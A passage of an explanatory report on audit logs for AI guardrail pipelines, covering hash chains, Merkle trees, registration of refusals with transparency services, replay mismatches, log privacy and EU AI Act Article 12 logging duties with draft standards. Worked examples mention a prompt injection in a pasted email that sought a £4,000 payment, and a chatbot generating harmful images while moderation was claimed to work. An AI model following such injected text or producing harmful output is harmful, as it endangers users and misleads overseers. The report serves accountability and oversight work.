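| Source | Examples of events | Information recorded | Reason for recording it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | `FineTuneStart`, `Evaluation` | Versions of code and data, settings, results | To show what the company knew when it approved the model |
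| Deployment | `DeploymentCompleted`, `ServingConfigChanged` | Prompt template, retrieval settings, groups of users | To establish what was running at a given time |
| Operation | `GuardrailTriggered`, `IncidentOpened` | Request details, often as hashes, with pointers to fuller logs | To connect a complaint to a version |
| Human decisions | `Approval`, `RiskWaiver`, `Attestation` | The person responsible, their reason, scope and conditions | To show who allowed something and why |

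The last row is the most valuable addition, because technical monitoring tools often omit these decisions. A risk waiver records that someone permitted an exception to a normal control, perhaps for a limited time. This format would fit well for GDS's decision to put all of GOV.UK Chat's guardrails in one prompt when a deadline was approaching and the false positive rate was unknown.

Every event has the same core fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Each event also has space for free-form details. An industry can add rules, such as requiring approval before any deployment. The core has no field for an individual user's request, so a guardrail pipeline would need to put a shared request identifier in the details of each event. Otherwise an auditor could see that a guardrail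 fired but might not be able to connect it to the other stages.

The log is append-only, so people can add entries but not change or remove old ones. Auditors can check its integrity, filter it to build a timeline, compare two releases and export the relevant part. A company that doesn't want to share its log can give others a signed reference to an entry, with a few harmless details such as the model's version. In the Vienna loan example, the credit agency could send such a reference with each score so that an auditor could match the bank's file to the agency's.

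The researchers also wrote a small open-source Python library that implements part of the design. It attaches to a popular training tool, logs requests to a web service, and lets staff enter approvals, waivers and attestations from the command line. A separate function checks the log and reports where the first inconsistency occurs. The library shows that a developer can add such a log with little code. The paper describes the overhead as modest but reports no measurements of speed or storage, and no trial with auditors. It also acknowledges that a trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another.

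### What agent systems record now

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works relevant to tracing what AI agents do. Most of the systems it compares do one or two things well. Monitoring tools such as AgentOps and AgentTrace log an agent's steps, including its tool calls and use of memory. Other systems link each claim in an answer to a source. Agent-Sentry tracks where the values in a tool call came from, so it could have recorded that the account number for the £4,000 payment came from the pasted email, not the customer's own words.

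The survey distinguishes links by how they got into the record. Software can directly log that a model used a document. Whether the document changed the result has to be inferred, usually by removing it and running the system again. An agent's own statement about what it relied on is the weakest evidence. Wang and colleagues advise companies to log individual steps and spend the rest of the budget on being able to replay them, because even a log of every token wouldn't establish causes. For example, recording the injection score more precisely would not have told the bank that the fraud model would have blocked the payment.

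The survey found little reporting of protection against later edits to logs. The system descriptions it compared don't establish that an outsider could detect a changed log. The survey selected works by following citations from 15 starting points, so it may have missed some systems. It also found no agreed way to measure how complete a trace is, since the missing events are unrecorded. One possible test is to run an agent in a system that logs everything and compare that log with the trace being tested.

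### A record of the blocked payment

A useful record for the bank's customer could be quite short. The entries here are invented, and the scores come from the earlier example.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request | P-0193, received 4 December 2026 at 14:02:11 UTC | Which request is this, and which other entries belong to it? |
| Input | Hash of the message and email, with the text in a separate store | What exactly did the pipeline check? |
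| Policy | Payments policy 31, approved by the head of payments | Which rules applied, and who answers for them? |
| Models | Assistant 5.1, injection classifier 7.2, fraud model 4.0 | Which software would an auditor have to run again? |
| Stage outputs | Rule 1: injection score 0.86, threshold 0.80, block | What did each stage return? |
| Stages skipped | Rules 2, 3 and 4, because rule 1 had blocked | Which checks never ran, and why? |
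| Combination rule | Version 12: run in order, stop at the first block | How did the stage outputs become a verdict? |
| Verdict | Block, payment not sent | What did the pipeline do? |
| Message shown | "Remove the pasted text and try again." | What did the customer learn? |
| Reviewer | None | Did a person take part? |
| Run afterwards | Fraud score 0.74, would have blocked | Would another stage have given the same verdict? |

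The bank should keep the last field separate from the stage outputs, because the fraud score was not part of the original decision and a record that mixed the two would wrongly suggest that both rules had acted. But the score does show that the message was bad advice. An auditor could search for every customer who received that message when another stage would also have blocked the request.

If nobody reviewed a case, entering "None" under "Reviewer" is better than leaving the field blank, because a blank could also mean that nobody filled it in. If a member of staff reviews the case later, the bank should add a new entry with the person's role, reason and decision. Changing the original entry would make it look as though someone had taken part from the start.

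### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good function such as SHA-256, finding two different texts with the same hash is impractical.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the bank's log has three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

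| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:11, request P-0193 received | `GENESIS` | `a41f` |
| 2 | 14:02:12, rule 1 blocked it with a score of 0.86 | `a41f` | `7c02` |
| 3 | 16:40:05, a reviewer upheld the block | `7c02` | `e95b` |

The software calculates each entry's hash from its content and the previous entry's hash. If someone later changes 0.86 to 0.96 to make the block look more justified, the hash of entry 2 is no longer `7c02`. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

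The bank could hide the change by recalculating the hashes of entries 2 and 3 as well. The new chain would be consistent but would end in a hash other than `e95b`. An auditor would notice only if someone outside the bank had kept the original final hash. The same applies if the bank deletes entry 3, because the first two entries still form a valid chain. The Python library's checking function would accept both altered logs, since it tests only whether the file is consistent with itself. For stronger protection, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* suggests signatures, or anchoring the log to an external timestamping or transparency service.

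A Merkle tree makes it easier to prove that one entry is in a large log. The software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. For three entries:

h₁ = hash(entry 1), h₂ = hash(entry 2), h₃ = hash(entry 3)

h₁₂ = hash(h₁, h₂)

root = hash(h₁₂, h₃)

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the bank gives the customer the entry, h₁ and h₃. The customer calculates h₂, h₁₂ and the root, then compares this root with the one the bank published on the day. The customer doesn't need to see the other entries, which may concern other people. In a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

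Both methods can prove that nobody has changed an entry since an outsider received the final hash or the root, but not that the entry was accurate or that the bank logged every event. If faulty software recorded 0.86 when the classifier had returned 0.68, the chain would preserve the mistake. A request that never reached the log would leave no gap in the chain.

### Registering refusals with an outside service

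One proposal tries to make some missing events visible. It uses the work of SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), a group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. In the group's design, which the IETF published in June 2026, a company signs a statement and registers it with a transparency service. The service adds the statement to a log and returns a receipt as proof that the log contains it.

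*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) applies this to refusals. The draft cites an incident in January 2026 in which the chatbot Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider claimed its moderation was working. Outsiders could not check how often the system had refused.

Under the proposal, an AI service records an `ATTEMPT` when a request arrives, before any safety check begins. It then records exactly one outcome: `DENY`, `GENERATE` or `ERROR`. In a complete log, the number of attempts equals the total number of outcomes. If a company registers 1,000 attempts, 40 denials, 955 answers and 3 errors, an auditor knows that two requests have no recorded outcome. They might still be in progress, or the company might not have logged what happened. The auditor has to compare these counts, because the transparency service doesn't.

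The required fields are too few to explain a verdict. A denial must include the time, the system that issued it and the attempt it belongs to. The model, the policy, the risk score, the reason and any human involvement are optional. The bank could comply with a record that didn't identify rule 1. Companies can add their own fields, but the draft doesn't define any for individual stages, skipped checks or the combination rule.

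Fallbacks also fit poorly. When Claude Fable 5 declines a request and Opus 4.8 answers it, the natural entry is `GENERATE`, because the service generated an answer. An auditor counting denials would then miss every successful fallback.

The proposal is an individual draft, not an IETF standard. The latest version, from 24 October 2026, expires in April 2027 unless a new one replaces it. Its claims have become more modest. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs*, an early version, replaced the term "Negative Proof" with "Verifiable Refusal Record". The October version no longer states that recording attempts first "prevents" selective logging, only that it makes some of it detectable.

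A company can still leave a request out completely, and Kamimura acknowledges that the mechanism alone can't detect this. A registered refusal proves only that the company claimed to have refused something at a certain time, not that the refusal was correct. A service could make omissions easier to catch by giving every user a receipt as soon as their request arrives. A user whose receipt had no matching outcome would then have evidence of an omission.

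### Why a replay may not match

An auditor with the bank's record can replay the verdict in steps. The first is to check the combination rule, which doesn't require running a model. A score of 0.86 is above 0.80, so version 12 of the rule should return "block" every time, and any other result means the record or the rule's version is wrong. The auditor can then run the injection classifier on the stored text to see whether it still returns about 0.86. A run of the whole pipeline, including the assistant, is the hardest to reproduce.

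| Why the result differs | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| The provider has changed or retired a model | The same model name now leads to a newer version | Exact version identifiers, contracts that keep old versions available, or downloadable weights |
| Numbers round differently between runs | A score just above the threshold falls just below it | Recording hardware and numerical settings, and software that gives the same result however many requests it processes together |
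| The model chooses different words | The assistant summarises the email differently, so the next stage receives different text | Storing each stage's input and testing the stages separately |
| Context is missing | The original verdict depended on earlier flags, a retrieved document or a temporary routing decision | Recording the context, or a reference to the version used |

Numerical variation alone changed some verdicts in Khatri's tests of probes, and the problem grows with each added stage. If each of four stages independently reproduces its output 97% of the time (an invented figure), all four match in about 89% of replays.

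A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence that a record is false. Suppose a language model blocks a text 95% of the time. Even if the record is accurate, ten replays will all end in a block only about 60% of the time. The auditor should run the stage many times and report how often it blocks. If it never blocks in 100 runs, the record is probably wrong or lacks some of the context. If it blocks in half, the record may well be right, but the customer can reasonably object that the verdict was close to a coin toss.

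When the old model is gone, test results from when it was in use can partly replace a replay. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026), another individual IETF draft, proposes a signed report of attempted attacks on a system that controls AI agents. For each attack, the report contains the exact error message and the complete log of the attempt, so a reader can check that the forbidden action is absent. The report also contains a seed, a value that determines the identifiers used in the tests, so an operator can't present an old log as the result of a new run.

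The report also records attacks that succeed, so a valid signature doesn't mean that the system refused every attack. To check that, the reader has to compare the two totals. Sabey also acknowledges that operators run their own tests and that a report doesn't establish which build they tested. The bank could test a stricter version than the one its customers use. Even an honest report covers only the attacks in the test, so it can't show what happened to the £4,000 payment.

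### How much to keep

A full record of the payment would include the customer's message, an email that someone else may have written, the payee's account and perhaps a reviewer's name. Singh and colleagues warn that provenance can itself be sensitive, and *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* adds that companies could misuse logs to watch workers or users. It recommends recording details about a request in preference to its text.

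Hashing a customer's request hides its contents less well than it seems to. Suppose an attacker has the hash and can guess everything in the request except the amount. Trying every whole number of pounds up to £10,000 takes at most 10,000 attempts, which a laptop can finish in well under a second. The usual remedy is to add a long random value, called a salt, to the request before hashing it, and to store the salt separately. An early revision of Kamimura's draft dropped salting as a requirement.

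Salting also makes an append-only log easier to reconcile with deletion. The bank keeps the text and the salt outside the log and deletes both when it no longer needs them. The hash stays in the log, so the chain remains valid. The remaining record reveals practically nothing about the message, but an auditor can no longer run the message through the classifier, as is also the case with zero data retention.

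Wang and colleagues describe a similar conflict, in which removing private material from a trace can also remove what an auditor needs to check. They suggest that protecting the trace's structure (its items, connections and order) may be enough. An auditor could then detect a deleted stage without reading the customer's email, but couldn't tell whether a stage had judged the email correctly.

Kamimura's draft requires a hash of the prompt and forbids storing the original. If the ban applies only to the registered record, the company can keep the text elsewhere for appeals. If it applies to the whole service, the user may be the only one who still has the text. An auditor could check the user's copy against the hash, but the copy would have to match the original exactly, including spaces.

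A reasonable compromise would be for the bank to keep the short record of every request for as long as a customer can complain. It would keep the text only of requests it blocked or held, plus a random sample of those it allowed, so that auditors can look for missed harm. The bank would restrict access and log who read what. One drawback is that it would keep the messages of wrongly blocked customers longer than most others. Those customers should at least be able to have the text deleted once they decide not to appeal or a reviewer corrects the mistake.

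## The EU logging duty and the standards that say what to record

The bank can decide how much of that record to keep, except where the EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. Under amendments that the European Parliament and the Council adopted in June 2026, Article 12 of the Act will require these systems to log events from 2 December 2027 if they stand alone, and from 2 August 2028 if they are part of a regulated product. Two technical standards that should supply the details were still in development in late October 2026.

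### What Article 12 requires

The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must build in this capability. Notes that staff write after a complaint would not meet this requirement.

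The second paragraph requires a level of traceability that suits the system's intended purpose. The system must be able to log events relevant for:

- identifying situations in which it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification (a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose)
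- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor how it operates.

Explaining a verdict to the person it affected is not one of these purposes, though a log that serves them may happen to contain the explanation. The paragraph doesn't name any data that every log must contain. aai-institute's *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers, concludes that companies have to decide what to record based on the system's purpose and their own risk assessment.

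The third paragraph gives a minimum list of what to log, but only for remote biometric identification, which typically means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database. These systems must log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Someone the police stopped after a false match could learn a good deal from these logs, but the logs wouldn't have to show how close the match was, because the list omits the similarity score and the threshold.

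*Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, wrongly presents these items as a minimum for all high-risk systems. The mistake is understandable, since the rest of Article 12 contains nothing as specific.

### How long the logs last

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

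Six months is a short time to keep logs of a disputed verdict. The first ruling in Danny Mekić's case against X came almost nine months after the restriction, even though he had started complaining within days. A rejected job applicant might need that long just to suspect that software was involved.

Under Article 21, a national authority can obtain a provider's logs if it gives reasons for its request. An applicant would have to rely instead on the GDPR's right of access or on the right to an explanation in Article 86, and neither guarantees her the whole log.

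### One filter in two services

Suppose a content filter scores text for sexual and violent material and blocks anything at 0.80 or above. A woman applying to work in a children's home writes a cover letter about supporting survivors of abuse, and the filter gives it 0.83. (The filter, the applicant and all the scores are invented.)

She first pastes the letter into a general chatbot that uses this filter and asks for help with her spelling. The filter blocks the request. Article 12 almost certainly doesn't require the chatbot's provider to log this, because it covers only high-risk systems, and helping with writing doesn't make a system high-risk. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring, or if it belongs to a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment.

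The filter's safety purpose doesn't by itself make it a "safety component" under the Act. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which contains the June amendments, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A filter for suicidal messages could meet that description, but Article 12 would normally apply only if the filter were also part of a regulated product, such as a talking toy that needs an outside assessment.

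EU law can therefore give a company a reason to run a guardrail without requiring it to log what the guardrail did. The amendments ban AI systems that can foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. The preamble gives "runtime prompt guardrails" and content filters as examples, and says safeguards should reduce misuse "demonstrably". The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. An image service would be wise to keep evidence that its guardrails work, but the ban alone doesn't bring the service under Article 12.

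The woman then applies through a recruitment tool with the same filter. The filter withholds her letter, so a language model ranks her on her CV alone. She scores 58, below the 65 needed for an interview. With the letter she would have scored 71. The tool can have a second model reread whatever the filter withholds, but this employer has switched that option off. She receives a standard rejection.

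Annex III covers AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so the recruitment tool is high-risk. If its provider sells the filter as part of the tool, the logging duty should cover the filter too. This is less certain if the employer buys the filter separately and puts it in front of the tool, because the filter's supplier could argue that it sells a general component with no connection to recruitment. A filter that only matches words on a list might not be an AI system, because the definition that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces covers systems that infer how to generate their outputs.

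The supplier might also rely on an exemption in Article 6 for systems that perform a narrow procedural task and don't materially influence a decision. Here, removing offensive text lowered the applicant's score by 13 points and lost them an interview, even though the task sounds procedural. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and a tool that ranks applicants normally does. A provider that claims the exemption must still register the system in an EU database, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026), so authorities can find out who has claimed it.

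Even if the logging duty covers the filter, the provider has to decide whether this event is "relevant". One withheld letter could be an ordinary mistake, but regularly withholding letters from people who work with abuse survivors, most of whom may be women, could be discrimination. The provider can only discover that pattern if it has already logged the individual cases.

An employer could also use the general chatbot to rank applicants, a use its provider never intended. This change of purpose can make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. But the filter would still run on the chatbot company's servers, so the employer wouldn't have the filter's logs and couldn't keep them.

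Annex III makes an exception for fraud detection. For the loan refused in Vienna, Article 12 would therefore require a log for the credit score but might not require one for a separate fraud check, even though either could end the application.

### The international standard

ISO and IEC, which write technical standards used worldwide, are developing ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging. *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), is the European edition of the November 2025 draft. In such documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility, so the choice of verb can determine whether an auditor will find something in the log.

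The draft groups the triggers for logging into three categories. The examples in the last column come from the recruitment tool.

| Category | Triggers in the draft | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual input, possible attacks, a user's request and its outcome | The filter withholds a letter |
| Automated monitoring | Attacks, unwanted bias, input outside the system's intended range, changes in a model's behaviour over time | A monitor finds that the filter blocks twice as many letters as last month |
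| Human oversight | Interventions by people | A recruiter restores a withheld letter |

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, lists what logs must contain. Most of it concerns errors: the code and message, the severity, any retries or fallbacks, whether the system notified the user, and how it recovered. Logs also need timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

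This list suits software failures better than guardrails that work as designed. Nothing has failed when the filter withholds a letter at 0.83, and Anthropic's API reports success when Claude Fable 5 declines a request and Opus 4.8 answers it. A provider could reasonably conclude that the requirements for errors don't apply to either event.

Under the draft, each organisation sets its own rules for who may read, write or delete stored logs. VDE explains that organisations should keep logs long term only if the law requires it, and should back them up securely. An outside party can get access if it has permission and can guarantee that it will store the logs securely and delete them once it no longer needs them. These conditions would suit an auditor who signs a contract but would be hard for a rejected applicant to meet.

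An annex suggests a structure for the data, called a sample information model. The annex is "informative", so companies can adapt or ignore it. The main text similarly lists what a typical entry "can" include: a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. VDE points out that the standard imposes no fixed schema.

### The European standard

The European draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), connects logging to the AI Act. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that, under a 1991 agreement between ISO and CEN, the international standard supplies the technical basis and the European one builds on it. The European draft adopts parts of ISO/IEC 24970 as requirements, adds rules for remote biometric identification and maps its clauses to the Act in an annex. Once the EU has cited a European standard of this kind in its Official Journal,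 a system that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Companies can comply in other ways, but they then have to prove it without that presumption.

Under the draft, the provider chooses a level of traceability by answering questions about possible harm. If a harm could be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs for as long as it takes to identify and attribute the harm, which could be well over six months. The definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights whether or not the person is aware of it, which fits an applicant who doesn't know that a filter withheld her letter. A provider could object that a lost interview is reversible because the applicant can apply elsewhere, and the draft's wording doesn't settle whether it is.

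It defines traceability narrowly. The logs should let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The recruitment tool would pass that test because its filter blocked a letter that scored above the threshold, as the provider had designed it to. The log could prove this even if nobody asked whether the letter should have reached the ranking model.

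### How far the standards have got

Voting on the international draft closed in February 2026. By 5 June it had reached the final-draft stage, at which members normally vote on a text without changing its substance. Some of the November wording could have changed before that stage. The European draft was open for public enquiry from 28 May to 27 July, according to *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026), a listing by ISS, the Serbian standards body.

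As far as the public listings show, neither has since become a harmonised standard. European Parliament Research counted only one harmonised standard for the AI Act on 21 October. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286, which covers quality management and so doesn't specify what a log must contain. The German standards body DIN lists the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft on its undated project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

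The Commission first set an April 2025 deadline for the standards on high-risk systems, then extended it to August 2025. After both deadlines had passed, CEN and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, announced emergency measures to finish by the end of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). These included having a small group of experts complete six of the most delayed drafts. But the catalogue entries for the two logging drafts give publication dates of 30 May 2027 for EN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970.

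If those dates hold, companies will have about six months before the duty begins for stand-alone systems. The Commission will take up part of that time, because it reviews each standard against the Act before citing it, as its *General FAQ* explains. The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk rules when the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates because companies could plan around them, but this means the duty will begin even if the standards are late again.

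### What a compliant log would show

Suppose an auditor asks the tool's provider for everything it logged about the rejected applicant and gets three entries:

| Time | Component | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2028, 10:14:07 | Filter 4.1 | Cover letter withheld |
| 10:14:08 | Ranking model 2.3 | Score 58 |
| 10:14:09 | Applicant portal | Result sent |

Whether this log complies depends largely on the provider's risk assessment. The log is quite useful because it shows that the filter acted before the ranking model did. But the auditor can't see from it that the letter was only 0.03 above the threshold, that the tool could have reread the letter, or what the applicant was told. The next table compares these gaps with the wording of the two drafts and VDE's summary.

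| What the auditor wants to know | Required | Recommended, or left to the provider | Not specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which stage withheld the letter | An accurate entry, if the event is relevant to a risk | How much detail to include | An entry for every stage's output |
| Which checks never ran | Possibly an entry for a check that should have run and didn't | An entry for a check that the employer switched off | The reason for skipping a check |
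| The score and the threshold | Nothing specific | The score, as part of an entry's data | The threshold in force |
| The order of the rules | Links between related entries, if risk, purpose and technical feasibility call for them | Entries in the order of events | The combination rule |
| The message the applicant saw | Whether the system notified a user about an error | The outcome of her request | The exact wording |

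The European draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't occur, so whether a skipped check is logged depends on whether it was expected to run. If the second model should have reread the letter but crashed, the missed check is an event. It arguably isn't one if the employer had switched the model off, because nobody expected it to run, even though the result for the applicant is the same. By the same reasoning, the log of the bank's blocked payment would omit the fraud check, because the pipeline skipped it by design.

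Logs may be weaker evidence of the order of events than they should be. VDE presents timestamps as required, but the draft's clause on traceability only recommends them. It also recommends, where technically feasible, that entries follow the order of events. If a company does use timestamps, they must be as precise as the type of event and the system's purpose require. Times rounded to the second could be useless for a pipeline that finishes in a tenth of a second.

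The log identifies the filter as version 4.1, so an auditor might still find the threshold in that version's technical documentation, which providers have to keep for ten years. This works only if every employer using that version has the same threshold. If employers can set their own, the documentation will give the default, and the auditor will need a record of the employer's settings on 3 February.

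A compliant log may therefore lack several parts of the sample record for the bank's payment: the combination rule, the reason for each skipped stage, the message, and the later test of whether another stage would have blocked the request. A provider could include them all, but it could also comply without them if its risk assessment supported leaving them out.

### Flexible standards or a fixed schema

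One argument for flexibility is that high-risk systems vary widely. A single list of fields for recruitment tools, medical devices and systems that control a water supply would be either very short or mostly irrelevant to each. According to the international draft, developers also can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. Logging takes up storage and can slow a system down, and each additional field may expose something private about an applicant.

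Fixed lists also soon become outdated, and a formal standard takes years to revise. A fallback already doesn't fit well into any of Kamimura's three outcomes, and Anthropic changed its own response format within a week of releasing Fable 5.

Despite this flexibility, the international draft requires the provider to explain and justify in its technical documentation how it decided which events to log. An auditor could reject that justification. This is a safeguard for future applicants, but it doesn't help the woman whose letter the filter withheld, because rejecting the justification won't recreate an entry that the provider never logged.

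The main weakness of basing a log on the provider's own risk assessment is that the provider is most likely to omit the events whose importance it failed to foresee, and those events often lead to disputes. A fixed schema doesn't depend on the provider's foresight, and it makes omissions visible, since a reader can see that a "checks skipped" field is empty and ask why. It could also require every company involved to use a shared request identifier.

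*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that typical logs of high-risk AI systems, which record inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, are not enough for Article 12. It says many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, and proposes a minimum trace of how people and the system interact. The Act already sets a minimum for logs of remote biometric identification, which must include the identity of the people who verified a match.

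For guardrail pipelines, a short set of compulsory fields with room for additions seems the better choice. The set could consist of a request identifier, the version of each stage and of the combination rule, each stage's status (ran, skipped or failed), its output and threshold, the verdict, and a code for the message shown. Recording these fields does not require storing the text of the cover letter, so this would resolve most of the privacy objection. The set would not suit every system in Annex III, so it could go in a separate part of the standard that applies only where the verdict depends on several checks combined.

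Applicants and their representatives would have to persuade the standards committees to add the core, and those committees are hard for outsiders to follow. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how these standards are developed. A company that wants the core in its logs by December 2027 doesn't need to wait, because neither draft prevents it from recording more than the minimum.
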